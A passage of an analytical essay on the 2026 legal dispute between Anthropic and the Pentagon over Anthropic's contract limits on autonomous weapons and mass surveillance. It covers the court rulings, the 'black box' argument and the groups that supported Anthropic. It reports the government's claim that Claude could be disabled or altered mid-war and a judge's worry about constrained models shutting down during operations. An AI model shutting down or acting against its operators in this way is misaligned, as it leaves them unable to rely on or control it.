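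The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, but it objected to a company setting them.

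Restricting the military to "lawful" uses was a weaker limit than it sounds. Neither American law nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons. Amodei pointed out that the government can also legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, and he thought the law had not caught up with this. Anthropic was therefore using a contract to ask for stricter limits than the government had set for itself.

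### Two courts and a "black box"

The law that Lin considered lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. In a four-page memo justifying the law's use against Anthropic, Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. In court the government largely abandoned this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then argued that it had lost trust in Anthropic, citing the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

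The appeals court considered the second law and saw the motive differently. In its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. In September the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

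The two courts disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic's speech or protecting itself from a supplier that had refused its terms. Lin's view fits the public insults and the continued negotiations better. The appeals court's view also has some support, since Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years and the government acted only when the company refused the contract.

The government's lawyers also borrowed an argument from AI safety. They told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The ICRC objects to weapons with opaque machine learning for much the same reason. If the Pentagon cannot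 evaluate these models, it has grounds to keep every company's models out of autonomous weapons, but it used the argument only to exclude the one supplier that had asked for such a limit.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude. Its technology chief said in September that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site. The move took longer than planned because Claude was built into many systems.

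In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably grant Anthropic's pending request for a rehearing. The company argues that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

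### Unreliable machines, or machines that should never decide

Anthropic's position on weapons sounds like the humanitarian one but rests on a different objection. Amodei wrote that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and that using it this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted.

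If tests showed that a model misidentified one vehicle in 1,000 where soldiers misidentified one in 100, Anthropic's stated objection would lose most of its force, but Stop Killer Robots' objection to digital dehumanisation and Rosert and Sauer's argument from human dignity would be unaffected. Amodei came closest to these two positions when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" of trained troops, but he presented this too as a problem that oversight and guardrails could solve.

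His objection to mass domestic surveillance was closer to one of principle, because he called it "incompatible with democratic values" regardless of how well it works. But this objection protects only Americans, whereas IHL protects civilians of any nationality. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so its rules left a family in Iran or Yemen exposed to the surveillance and targeting that Khlaaf and her colleagues describe.

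The reliability objection is still useful to humanitarian advocates. While the models remain unreliable, it leads to the same rule as the dignity objection, and a general who dismisses arguments about dignity may listen to an engineer who says the product will fail. But, as Rosert and Sauer warned, the reliability argument weakens as the machines improve.

### Who took Anthropic's side

Many groups supported Anthropic in the Washington case. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) asked to file a brief supporting its request for emergency relief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists briefs from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic moral theologians, 149 former judges, former service secretaries and several technology trade associations. It lists only one outside brief for the government,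 from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

The docket does not list the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots, FLI or the Center for AI Safety. The legal questions concerned free speech, fair procedure and the Pentagon's powers, which are the expertise of civil liberties groups, so the absence of these five organizations does not prove indifference. For the same reason, filing a brief for Anthropic does not show that a group supports the company's limits on weapons. The trade associations, for example, stressed the disruption to companies whose products contained Claude.

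In the San Francisco case, thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the punishment would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". Hegseth also linked the weapons dispute to the catastrophic-risk movement when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. An opponent may treat the two causes as one even when their organisations are not working together.

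Humanitarian groups had good reason to keep their distance from Anthropic. The company had defended partly autonomous weapons as vital to democracy, and it told the Pentagon that it did not object to its tools being used in an operation that one of its executives had questioned. Catastrophic-risk advocates such as FLI objected instead to Anthropic's work on self-improving AI, and that objection would stand even if the company never sold to a military.

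The dispute is still evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. Anthropic, which is known for its warnings about catastrophic AI, risked revenue it estimated in the billions of dollars over limits that included one on autonomous weapons. Signatories of a joint statement risk far less. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, such as protecting its reputation with customers and staff, but these do not explain why it chose a limit on autonomous weapons in particular.

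The US government kept the two subjects separate even when dealing with Anthropic, and could cooperate with the company on a catastrophic risk without conceding on autonomous weapons. In April, while fighting Anthropic in court over weapons and surveillance, the government was discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, for cyber defence. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

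Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while the two companies expanded their work for the Pentagon.
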